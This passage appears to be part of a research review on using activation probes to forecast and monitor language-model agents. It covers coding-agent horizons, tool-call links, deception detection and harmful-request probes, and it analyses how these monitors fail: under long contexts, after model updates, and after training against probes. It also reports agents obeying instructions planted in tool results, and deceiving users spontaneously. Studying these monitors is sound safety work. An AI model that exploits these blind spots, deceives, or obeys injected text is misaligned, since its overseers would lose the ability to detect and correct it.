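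What activations can offer is information in a form that is easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, proposed a way to measure this. First choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. A predictor's surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Let H_V(a) be the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing x, and H_V(a | x) the lowest it can achieve after seeing x. The usable information is

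I_V(x → a) = H_V(a) − H_V(a | x)

For example, suppose an agent turns left if exactly one of two doors is open and right otherwise, and all four combinations are equally likely. Write x₁ and x₂ for the doors, with 1 for open and 0 for closed. The doors determine the turn, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. But a linear probe on x₁ and x₂ can do no better than guess, so it gets 0 bits of usable information. If the network also computes the product x₁x₂, then

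x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

equals 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn. This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can now predict every turn. The usable information has gone from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information has stayed the same.

The amount of usable information in the text or the activations depends on the family of predictors allowed. If the family includes a full copy of the agent, the text is at least as useful as the activations, because the copy can recompute the activations from the text. A finding that activations predict an action better than the text does therefore applies only to the particular predictors used to read the text.

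To measure what activations add to a set of known facts b, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) suggested comparing a predictor that sees only b with one that sees both, in a method they call conditional probing:

gain = H_V(a | b) − H_V(a | b, h_t)

A probe can show a positive gain without having decoded a plan. In the door example, it may have found a representation of "exactly one door is open" rather than a plan to turn left. We could test this by reversing the agent's instructions, so that one open door means a right turn. If the probe still predicts a left turn, it was decoding the state of the doors.

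### What each control rules out

Researchers use at least seven controls to rule out simpler explanations for a decoder's success, and each leaves something open.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck or a mistake in the scoring | Any fact about the situation |
| Control task with fixed random labels | A probe that memorises its inputs | Any fact about the situation |
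| Separate tasks for training and testing | Recalling how a familiar task turned out | General signs of difficulty |
| Observable baseline | The facts given to the baseline | Facts the baseline lacks |
| Text-only predictor | Whatever that predictor can extract from the text | Whatever takes a better reader |
| Repeated runs of the same task | Differences between tasks | What the agent has written or seen since the start |
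| Causal intervention | Information the agent doesn't use | A fact about the situation that the agent does use |

Shuffled labels are the weakest control. A probe trained on them has nothing to learn, so it will score close to chance on new runs whatever the probe trained on the real labels reads. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a more demanding test, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, so a high score is a warning that it has enough capacity to memorise. The decoder in the corridor would pass both tests, because it reads information that is present in the agent's internal state.

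A text-only predictor is a fair comparison only if it has had similar training and can process the text about as well. One good option is to run a different model of similar size on the same text and train a probe on its activations, as Zur and colleagues did. If that probe predicts the agent's actions just as well, the original decoder probably isn't reading anything specific to the agent.

Two runs restarted from the same text begin with the same activations, so a decoder gives the same prediction for both. We can check whether its predicted probability of each outcome matches the share of runs that end that way. We can also compare runs of one task after they have diverged. If the decoder correctly predicts which of them will fail, the difficulty of the task can't explain its accuracy.

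Interventions can mislead too. If we edited the robot's activations to represent the exit at the other end of the corridor, it would probably turn round, even though we had changed only its idea of where the exit is. The edits by Bush and colleagues are more convincing evidence of a plan, because they made a Sokoban agent take the long route while the short one was still open.

### When an agent needs its history

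Agents on long tasks build up more text than they can use efficiently, so the software around them often compresses older parts into a summary, which may leave out a detail the agent needs later. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, tested whether activations just before an action show a need to compress text or to recover a missing detail. They collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs on 600 questions and never split runs on the same question between training and test data.

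Software often compresses the history when it gets long, so length is an obvious baseline. A predictor that used the context length, the turn number and the type of the last tool had an AUC of 0.758 for compression and 0.549 for recall. Linear probes on the last layer of Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall.

The recall result seems the more impressive of the two because its baseline, which didn't include the task, was barely better than chance. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only its instructions and the task, with none of the agent's history, a probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.717 for recall, compared with 0.780 for the same kind of probe with the full history. About three-quarters of the probe's advantage over chance was therefore available before the agent did anything, presumably because some questions require more looking back than others. For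 compression, the task alone gave 0.604 and the full history 0.829, so most of that signal did come from the run.

The researchers also tried a text-only predictor based on word frequencies in the two most recent rounds of interaction. It reached 0.616 for compression and 0.610 for recall. The fairest comparison is with a probe on the activations of a model that had read only the task and those two rounds. That probe did clearly better, reaching 0.776 and 0.761, although word frequencies are a crude representation of the text.

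This doesn't show that the agent plans its memory use. The probes predict another language model's labels for when the agent needed to compress or recall, not what the agent went on to do. In the finished system, Qwen3.5-9B reads the transcript of a separate acting model, and a probe on Qwen's activations triggers compression. That probe can't read a plan inside the acting model, because it has no access to that model's activations.

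### Links between tool calls

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, compared a probe with an unusually wide range of baselines. Their agent, Qwen3-32B, handled customer requests for a simulated shop. If one tool call returns a customer's ID and a later call uses that ID, the later call depends on the earlier one. The probe used the activations at the end of both calls to predict whether they were linked in this way. The data covered 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs, of which 286 pairs were linked.

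| What the predictor used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations, with shuffled labels | 0.491 |
| Positions of the two calls and number of calls | 0.792 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| Positions, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Activations | 0.869 |

The probe does much better than the shuffled-label baseline, but the positions alone provide about four-fifths of its advantage over chance. Adding the text features brings this to about nine-tenths. The remaining gap of 0.039 is statistically reliable (95% interval 0.012 to 0.063), so the activations did add some predictive information beyond these particular baselines.

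The text alone determines whether two calls are linked, because the researchers counted two calls as linked if at least four consecutive characters of the first call's output reappeared in the second call's arguments. A program that applied this rule would have an AUC of 1. The probe beat the text baseline only because that baseline used a rougher measure of overlap.

How much the activations add also varies by benchmark. For indirect links, which pass through at least one other call, the probe's AUC was about 0.16 higher than the position baseline's in the simulated shop and on the ToolHop benchmark. On ComplexFuncBench, where the order of the calls reveals more, the gain was 0.06. On TaskBench, where the model lists all its calls at once, there was no gain. The probe therefore has to be compared with a baseline measured on the same benchmark.

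The researchers changed the tools' responses in two ways to see what the probe was sensitive to. Swapping an ID for another valid one hardly affected the links the probe decoded, whereas emptying a response, which forced the agent to adapt, affected them considerably. This suggests that the probe tracks how calls connect more than the values they pass. But a later call would have used the swapped value in only 32 of 120 cases, so the swap test was fairly weak.

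Sun and Kazakov also copied activations at the earlier call between runs whose links differed. The probe's reading at the later call shifted by only about 0.008, and the agent's next tool call never changed. The same happened with Llama-3.3-70B. The information apparently travels through the network, but there is no evidence that the agent uses it to choose a tool. The probe also doesn't forecast anything, because it needs the activations from the later call.

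### Past and future behaviour

A decoder can seem to predict a behaviour when it has only detected that the behaviour has started. For example, if a model's reasoning includes a sentence such as "I shouldn't help with this", a refusal is easy to predict.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* tested this with two sets of linear probes. One set was trained on activations from throughout the response, including early reasoning, and the other only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour is already in the text. Both estimated how likely the model was to behave in a certain way, such as complying with a harmful request or obeying an instruction hidden in other text. The researchers measured the actual likelihood by stopping the model after each sentence and having it complete the response at least ten times.

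Probes trained on the whole response identified the more likely outcome 64–91% of the time, depending on the model and the behaviour. Probes trained only on final answers did much worse early in the reasoning but gradually caught up, and did about equally well on the final answers. The researchers conclude that models represent future behaviour differently from past behaviour.

The second set of probes was not trained on reasoning text, so part of this gap may simply come from general differences between reasoning text and answers. A cleaner test would train the second set on reasoning sentences in which the behaviour had already appeared.

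The repeated runs show that the prompt often doesn't determine the outcome. The outcome varied across ten responses to the same prompt for 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour. In one example, the model complied with a harmful request about 70% of the time if its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to", but 40% if it began "Alright, so I need to".

The researchers then used slightly more flexible probes to guide the model. At each point, the model wrote ten candidate sentences, and the software kept the one the probe rated most or least likely to lead to the behaviour. Without this guidance, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model preferred a smaller immediate reward to a larger later one in 46% of answers. Guidance raised this to 89% in one direction and lowered it to 5% in the other. All ten candidates follow the same text, so the probe must have detected differences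 between them rather than reading only the prompt.

It is less clear whether the activations were necessary. A good reader might have ranked the candidates just as well from the text alone, especially when a sentence openly favoured one of the options. The study compared its probes with random guessing and with each dataset's average, but not with a predictor trained on the text.

### The coding agents reconsidered

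Silva and colleagues report the longest horizon for a language agent. In their coding runs, probes still did slightly better than chance 50 steps ahead. They used shuffled labels and kept the training and test tasks separate, but neither control rules out persistence, task difficulty or the stage of the run as an explanation for the result.

Persistence matters because the label changes only when the agent edits the program. The median run has two edits in about 52 steps, or one every 26 steps. If edits came at random at this rate, the chance of no edit would be 68% over the next 10 steps and 38% over the next 25.

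The paper doesn't estimate how much of the horizon persistence could explain, but its totals allow a rough calculation. Suppose that edits come at random, r per step, and that each edit replaces the label with a new one unrelated to the old. Then a probe that reads only the current program will have

AUC at k steps = 0.5 + (AUC now − 0.5) × e^(−rk)

Laguna-XS.2, the model behind the main horizon curves, made an average of 2.9 edits per run on SWE-Bench-Verified and 5.3 on SWE-Bench-Pro. Dividing by the median run lengths of 55 and 56 steps gives r = 0.053 and r = 0.095. The table compares the result with the measured scores for whether the program passes all its tests. The persistence rows come from this rough calculation, not from the paper.

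| | Now | 25 steps ahead | 50 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified, measured | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench-Verified, persistence alone | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench-Pro, measured | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench-Pro, persistence alone | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

On SWE-Bench-Verified, persistence could account for the whole curve. On SWE-Bench-Pro, it leaves a gap of about 0.12 at 25 steps and 0.10 at 50. A plan for particular edits should become much less informative between 25 and 50 steps, as the agent sees test results and revises the plan. A gap that hardly shrinks is more likely to come from something that stays the same throughout the run, most obviously task difficulty.

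Task difficulty can be a very strong predictor of success. In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, another agent's results were consistent on most tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. Someone who knew only whether that agent solved a task always, sometimes or never could predict whether an attempt succeeded, with an AUC of about 0.92. That figure is somewhat too high because the groups are based on the same five attempts they are used to predict. But even a poor guess at the difficulty, perhaps from the length and clarity of the bug report, would be enough for an AUC of 0.60.

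The probes may also score better by detecting how far along a run is. The benchmark's tests fail at the start of every task, so the label for full correctness is always negative until the first edit. A probe can get these cases right by detecting that the agent hasn't changed anything yet. Such cases should be common in the horizon experiment, which leaves out the last 50 steps of each run. Runs stop after 100 steps, so only the first 50 can count. This might be why Laguna's probe for the current program scored 0.82 on SWE-Bench-Pro in the horizon experiment but 0.73 in the main one, which used whole runs.

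The persistence calculation could be wrong in either direction. Its edit rates come from all runs, while the curves come only from the longer ones, in which the agent may have edited more or less often per step. A program that fails its tests will often still fail after an edit, so real labels persist longer than the formula assumes. The calculation shows that the probes could produce the published curves without any information about future edits, but it can't show that they lack that information.

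The missing baseline is a predictor that uses the current test result, the step number, the number of edits so far and the task description. If adding the activations improved its predictions, the activations would contain information beyond persistence and these signs of difficulty. It would also help to score the cases with an edit in between separately and to compare runs of the same task, of which there are up to ten. Silva and colleagues have released their runs, so other researchers could do much of this without running the agents again.

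### Forecasting from past actions

A baseline that ignores both the activations and most of the text can still predict an agent's next action fairly well. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduced each message in a run to a type of activity, such as searching or editing. Each dataset had between 6 and 42 types. They then counted which activities followed which:

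P(next is a, given that the last was q) = (times a followed q + 1) / (times anything followed q + number of types)

Adding 1 prevents an activity from getting a probability of zero just because it never followed q in the training runs. Across five datasets, knowing the last activity reduced the average surprise about the next one from 2.44 bits to 0.93. The best method, which combined the last activity with the several before it, reduced the average only a little further, to 0.73.

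The researchers also gave these probabilities, along with common continuations, to the language model gpt-4.1-mini. It named the next activity correctly 45.6% to 100% of the time, depending on which of eight datasets was used. Its accuracy was 70.5% for a coding agent and 57.3% for an airline customer-service agent. In similar airline conversations, the probes of Wu and colleagues identified the next tool with 61–89% accuracy. The tests differ too much to show what activations add, but predicting from activity counts is a far more demanding baseline than always guessing the most common tool.

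Cho and colleagues found that a single table of transitions, built from the customer-service runs of four language models, covered everything each model did, though the models may have made the same choices at different rates. The tools and the task seem to largely determine which actions can follow which, so a decoder could learn a lot about an agent's next action without reading anything specific to that agent.

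Past actions also help predict failure. A classifier based on the activity table predicted failure with an AUC of 0.726 from the first half of a coding run and 0.773 from the whole run. Run length alone gave 0.659. A failure probe that reads activations halfway through a run should outperform a predictor like this one before anyone concludes that it reads the agent's intentions.

### Training a model to read the text

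The words an agent writes contain more information than its actions do, but an untrained reader can miss much of it. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) studied how likely a reasoning model is to give the same answer if it runs again. They measured this by running the model ten times on each prompt, then trained a forecaster to predict the result from the text of a single run. The forecaster was a copy of the reasoning model with a small prediction network attached.

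For Qwen3.5-2B, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.740 with the true values. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text without special training, reached 0.224 and 0.267. A study that uses a language model without such training as its text-only baseline may therefore greatly underestimate how much can be predicted from the text.

The researchers also tested which parts of the forecaster mattered, using a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think:

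| Version of the forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Copy of the model, fully trained, reading the whole run | 0.568 |
| Same, but starting from random weights | 0.477 |
| Model left unchanged, with only the prediction network trained | 0.475 |
| Copy of the model, fully trained, reading only the prompt | 0.348 |

The third version is essentially a probe, since it reads the original model's activations. It did no better than a network that started from random weights and learned only from the text of the training runs. The fully trained copy did best, so the original weights were a useful starting point, but the unchanged activations were not the best source of predictions. However, Levy and colleagues predicted how repeatable an answer is, and the ranking might be different for predicting an agent's next tool call.

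### Asking the agent to predict itself

A copy of the agent can also make the prediction directly, as in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise made the model write each tool call early, after a few stock sentences in place of its own reasoning. A prediction counted as correct only if the tool and all its arguments matched the call the agent made after its normal reasoning.

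Ji and colleagues found that, without special training, Qwen3-4B predicted 29.1% of its own calls across five benchmarks, and Qwen3.5-4B predicted 33.2%. The best smaller models from the same families, reading the same text, predicted 18.6% and 22.3% of those calls. The smaller models are less capable, as in the comparison by Bai and colleagues, so the gap doesn't establish that an agent has privileged knowledge of what it will do. A different model of the same size would be a fairer test, but Ji and colleagues didn't include one.

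The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples of its calls, then trained it with reinforcement learning, alternating between solving tasks and predicting its next call. Accuracy rose to 61.2% and 66.3%, and the agents solved slightly more of their tasks. The scores before training had therefore greatly underestimated how predictable a call can be from the text before it, much as the untrained readers' scores had for repeated answers.

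All these predictions are only one call ahead, and the study didn't test a probe on the same calls. The higher accuracy may also come partly from more regular calls rather than better prediction, because training changed the weights that produce both. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the trained models predict calls that the agents made before training.

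## Do decoders stay accurate when the agent's tasks or behaviour change?

Suppose a developer trains a probe to predict whether a coding agent will delete a file within the next five steps. It works well on test runs, so the developer turns it on for customers. At least three things can now differ from the training runs:

- **The inputs.** The training runs were all on small Python projects, but customers have large C++ ones, which produce activations the probe has never seen.
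- **The frequency of the action.** Deletions followed 10% of the moments in the training runs, but follow only 1% of the moments in customers' runs.
- **The link between activations and action.** The developer retrains the model, and the direction that used to mean "about to delete" now means something else. New tools can have the same effect. Once the agent can archive files, the internal state that used to precede a deletion may precede archiving instead.

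Researchers call any such difference a distribution shift.

### Rare actions and false alarms

A change in frequency can make a decoder much less useful even if it reads the activations as well as before. Suppose the probe catches 90% of the moments that lead to a deletion and raises a false alarm at 5% of the others. If a share p of all moments lead to a deletion, the share of alarms that are correct is

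0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

When p is 10%, 1,000 of every 10,000 moments lead to a deletion. The probe catches 900 of them and raises 450 false alarms, so 67% of its alarms are correct. When p is 1%, it catches 90 of 100 and raises 495 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. The AUC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common deletions are.

If the developer knows the new frequency, the probe's probabilities are easy to correct. The odds of a deletion have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, so the developer can divide the odds in every prediction by 11. A prediction of 50% becomes about 8%. This works only if the agent's internal states before deletions, and at other moments, still look the way they did in training.

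False alarms also add up over a run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. Over the 50 or so steps of a typical coding run, it would be 92%. False alarms in the same run probably cluster, which would make the real figures lower.

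Gao also tested whether a probe could predict if an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out instructions planted in tool results. Each case had ten attempts, and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the whole case. The probe's AUC was 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions at least once. Two other versions had thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases, but gave them in 19% and 20%.

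These numbers are imprecise because they come from fewer than the 40 positive cases Gao had wanted as a minimum. But they show how a probe can have a high AUC and still be useless as an alarm. To catch harmful cases with so few false alarms, a probe has to score them higher than nearly all the harmless ones.

### New tasks and new kinds of mistake

Silva and colleagues trained probes on one coding benchmark and tested them, unchanged, on the other. The AUC for full and partial correctness fell from 0.71–0.84 on the original benchmark to 0.63–0.78 on the new one, so the probes had learned more than features specific to one set of projects. But the shift was fairly mild, since both benchmarks use software-engineering tasks and the same agent software, and general signs of difficulty may look similar in both.

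The well-formedness probe fell to near chance when transferred in either direction between SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. Silva and colleagues attribute this to different rates of syntax failure. More than 92% of the programs on SWE-Bench-Verified parsed, compared with 52–57% on SWE-Bench-Pro. A difference in frequency can't lower an AUC by itself, so the kinds of failure probably differ between the benchmarks too. SWE-Bench-Pro includes languages such as C++ and TypeScript, and a probe trained on it may have learned signs of failure that don't occur in Python. The probe trained on SWE-Bench-Verified was already close to chance on its own benchmark, so it had little to transfer.

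Probes for mistakes in tool calls can detect kinds of mistake they weren't trained on. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 750 requests each from the BFCL benchmark and recorded the activations at the last token of each tool call. They then tested whether linear probes could tell incorrect calls from correct ones. The probes had an AUC above 0.80 at most layers in most models.

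The researchers next trained probes on some kinds of error, such as missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as invented tool names. The AUC was still above 0.75 for many models, and 0.05 to 0.1 higher for large models than for small ones. These probes detect mistakes in finished calls rather than forecasting them, although software could still block a call before it runs. The requests were also short and clearly specified, unlike many that a working agent receives.

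Robots provide a test with longer runs. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained a linear probe on successful runs to estimate how much of the task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. At time t, the alarm score is

estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

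If successful runs take 200 time steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe estimated that 0.8 of the task remained, the score would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, meaning that the robot is well behind schedule.

In 600 simulated runs of six tasks, 300 of them failures, the score separated failed from successful runs with an AUC of 0.909. A probe trained on three of the tasks and tested on the other three had an AUC of 0.900. On a real robot arm, the AUC for identifying the moments after a failure was 0.78 for familiar tasks and 0.81 for unfamiliar ones. Results for individual tasks were erratic. For pouring coffee beans, the AUC was 0.26, much worse than guessing, when the training data included that task, and 0.84 when it didn't. Each real task had only 20 test runs.

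The probe gave little early warning. In simulation, with a 5% false-alarm rate, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. Elapsed time alone might also explain much of the probe's success. If a failed run continues until time runs out, it will fall behind schedule almost regardless of what the activations contain, even on unfamiliar tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their probe with several other monitors, but not with one that used only elapsed time.

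Some probes transfer much less well:

- *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested probes on kinds of security weakness that were missing from their training data. They gave the vulnerable version of a function a higher score than the repaired version 61–67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In preliminary tests on weaknesses found mostly in C and C++, they performed at chance.
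- Probes that graded the proficiency of language learners lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of texts, according to *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026). They had apparently learned cues such as the topic and the language.
- Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones can fail on negated statements, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. They may have learned something that merely went along with truth in the training examples.

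Even a decoder trained for a new environment may not predict equally far ahead there. Ruan and colleagues trained separate failure probes for their text game and their simulated shop. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUC after the first round was 0.81 in the game but 0.59 in the shop, where it didn't reach 0.90 until the third round.

### Longer texts and conversations

An agent's text grows with every step, so a probe trained on short texts will soon run on much longer ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measured how much this affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code to up to a million tokens. They set the alarm thresholds on separate short prompts.

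| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 15% | 0.4% | 31% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |

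The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens. If a harmful request takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens, it contributes about 0.1% of the average. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this but raises more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score highly by chance. Averaging within short windows and using the highest average is a good compromise. Training on long prompts also works, but it took 22 times the resources.

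The probes' failures on multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become harmful over several messages, were harder to fix. All five probes still missed at least a quarter of these attacks, even though the training data included such conversations.

These probes classify user requests rather than predict what the model will do next. But a probe that averages over an agent's whole history would have the same problem if only a few tokens carried information about an upcoming action.

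### Deception with and without instructions

Harmful behaviour is often rare, so researchers collect examples by telling a model to misbehave. A probe trained on these examples may work less well when the model misbehaves without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two cases in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive the user, while others only gave it an incentive to.

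On spontaneous deception, a probe trained on spontaneous examples was 93.4% accurate, averaged over honest and deceptive replies. The best probe trained on instructed examples reached 89.3%, so the general signal transferred quite well. A more detailed probe, which also had to distinguish fabrication from omission, did not transfer. Trained on instructed examples, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 93% and 77% when trained on spontaneous ones.

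At the last token of the prompt, before the model had started its reply, even the probe trained on spontaneous examples predicted deception with only 53% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With instructed deception, the instruction is already in the prompt, so a probe can predict the deception just by detecting the instruction. An experiment on instructed behaviour could therefore suggest that probes can predict the behaviour far ahead, even if they can't when it arises naturally.

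Luikham tested only one model and used another language model to label which spontaneous replies were deceptive. In a check of 120 replies, the second model's ratings matched a human's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission.

### After a model update

Developers update their models often, and retraining every probe each time would be a lot of work. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, then changed the models without changing the probes. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests a model should refuse.

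Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in fewer than 4% of the cases tested. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. The frequency of large drops also depended on the target, at 57% of cases for personal information and 8% for requests the model should refuse.

In the cases Duan checked, retraining the probe on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so the information was usually still there, and fine-tuning had mostly moved it to a different direction.

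Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage from even larger updates. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC on an independent set of prompts changed by only −0.015 to +0.053. A moderate rotation need not matter much, since cos 35° is 0.82 and most of the signal still lies along the old direction.

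Differences between the two studies may explain the contrast. Duan counted results from six layers, including ones where probes were fragile, whereas Tsatsos chose the layers that best separated the two kinds of prompt. Tsatsos also didn't test personal information, the most fragile target in Duan's study. The probes Tsatsos tested weren't ready for use either, since they flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

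A probe's false-alarm rate can change sharply even when its AUC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by at most 0.006 in these 11 cases.

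This can happen if an update raises all of a probe's scores together. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts form a bell curve. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average flags 1% of them. If every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15%. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking, and therefore the AUC, stays the same.

None of these three studies tested forecasts of an agent's actions, or what happens when an agent gets new tools. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing new tools when they renamed existing ones, but the renamed tools still did the same things.

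According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training a model against a fixed probe can also make the probe unreliable, because the probe's score may fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### Brain decoders need regular recalibration

Brain–computer interfaces have a similar problem. They let people with paralysis control a cursor or another device by decoding their brain activity. The implanted electrodes can shift slightly within the tissue, and the signals they pick up can change within days or even hours, according to *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* reports that neurons' baseline firing rates can shift within minutes, and that what the neurons respond to often varies over days.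 A fixed decoder therefore gets steadily worse, and many decoders need daily recalibration.

Recalibrating a decoder usually requires the user to stop and repeat a set of instructed movements. Alignment is an alternative that works because neurons don't vary independently. The activity of a hundred neurons might mostly consist of ten shared patterns. On another day the electrodes may record different neurons, but those neurons still take part in much the same patterns. *A brain machine interface framework for exploring proactive control of smart environments* describes how researchers match the patterns from the two days so they can keep using the old decoder.

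Knowing how neural activity typically changes over time can also help when electrodes stop working. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* tested this in two monkeys after the loss of about 60% of the recording electrodes. The decoder used information about how activity had typically changed over time when more electrodes were available. It outperformed leading decoders by factors of 3.2 and 1.7, which corresponds to recovering 46% and 22% of the maximum performance.

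Realigning a decoder is easier with a language model than with a brain. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a probe doesn't get worse just because time has passed. After an update, researchers can run the same text through the old and new versions and compare the activations one by one, whereas they can't return a brain to an earlier state to repeat a recording.

### Do long-range predictions suffer more?

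None of these studies measures whether accuracy falls faster at long horizons than at short ones when conditions change. Silva and colleagues report transfer results for probes of the current program, but not for those that predict 25 or 50 steps ahead.

If new tasks make an agent replan more often, a decoder should lose more accuracy at long range than at short range, even if it reads the activations as well as before. For the imaginary agent with a 10% chance of replanning before each step, a perfect decoder was 93% accurate one step ahead and 51% accurate ten steps ahead. If the chance of replanning rises to 20%, these figures fall to 85% and 33%. Guessing would be 25% accurate, so the decoder's advantage over guessing shrinks by about a tenth at one step and by more than two-thirds at ten.

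However, long-range predictions could transfer better if they depend on something stable. If a probe detects that a task is hard, and hard tasks lead to failure on both benchmarks, its predictions 50 steps ahead may stay about as accurate. The same shift might therefore affect predictions of exact actions and predictions of final outcomes quite differently.

Researchers could test this by training probes for every horizon on one benchmark, running them on the other, and calculating what share of their advantage over chance remains at each horizon. They should also train new probes on the second benchmark for comparison, since accuracy could drop just because the agent is less predictable there. The public coding runs already contain most of the data needed.

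### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to train on more varied data. This is expensive, as it was with the long prompts for Gemini, and developers have to guess what users will do.

Another approach is to limit what the probe can learn. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* projected the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct onto a few principal components, the main directions along which the training activations vary. On three unfamiliar deception datasets, the resulting probes did nearly as well as probes trained on those datasets. However, it is difficult to choose components that will still work in the new setting.

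A simulator that predicts the agent's actions without reading its activations can also become inaccurate, as the damaged world models in Sokoban did.

After a model update, the fix that takes the least work is to recalibrate the probe by resetting its threshold. The developer runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and chooses the threshold that flags 1% of them. This requires no new labels, and in nine of the comparisons by Shire and Kim it brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold can't help if the probe no longer ranks harmful cases above harmless ones.

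In that case, realignment may work. Duan ran unlabeled text through the old and new models, learned a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 damaged cases, this recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought it back above 0.70. But Shire and Kim found that realignment often left the false-alarm rate far from its target, so the threshold may need resetting as well.

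Fully retraining a probe is much harder when it forecasts actions than when it judges a prompt, because the developer has to run the updated agent and wait to see what it does. If an action follows 1% of moments, collecting 100 examples takes about 10,000 moments. A probe that predicts 25 steps ahead also needs each run to continue for 25 steps after the moment it reads.

A program can flag activations that differ from those in the training data, but unfamiliar activations don't necessarily mean danger. One such detector in the robot study looked for activations unlike those of successful runs. Its AUC for detecting failures was 0.904 on familiar tasks but only 0.634 on unfamiliar ones, where even successful runs look unusual.

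Shire and Kim found something similar with model updates. A general test for changes in the scores correctly indicated no problem in only 54% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had neither doubled nor halved. Estimating the false-alarm rate directly from stored harmless prompts did so in 90% of these cases, and it detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

A decoder can also decline to make a prediction, as Gao's system does when it has too few examples to set a threshold safely. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If all m fall in the lowest 95% of harmless scores, the threshold will be too low for a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of this is 0.95^m, so m must be at least 59 to keep it below 5%. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 cases, too few even for a 10% false-alarm rate, so the system set no threshold, despite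 an AUC of 0.87.

A person or another system then has to decide. The Gemini researchers had their probe pass the roughly 8% of prompts with intermediate scores to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

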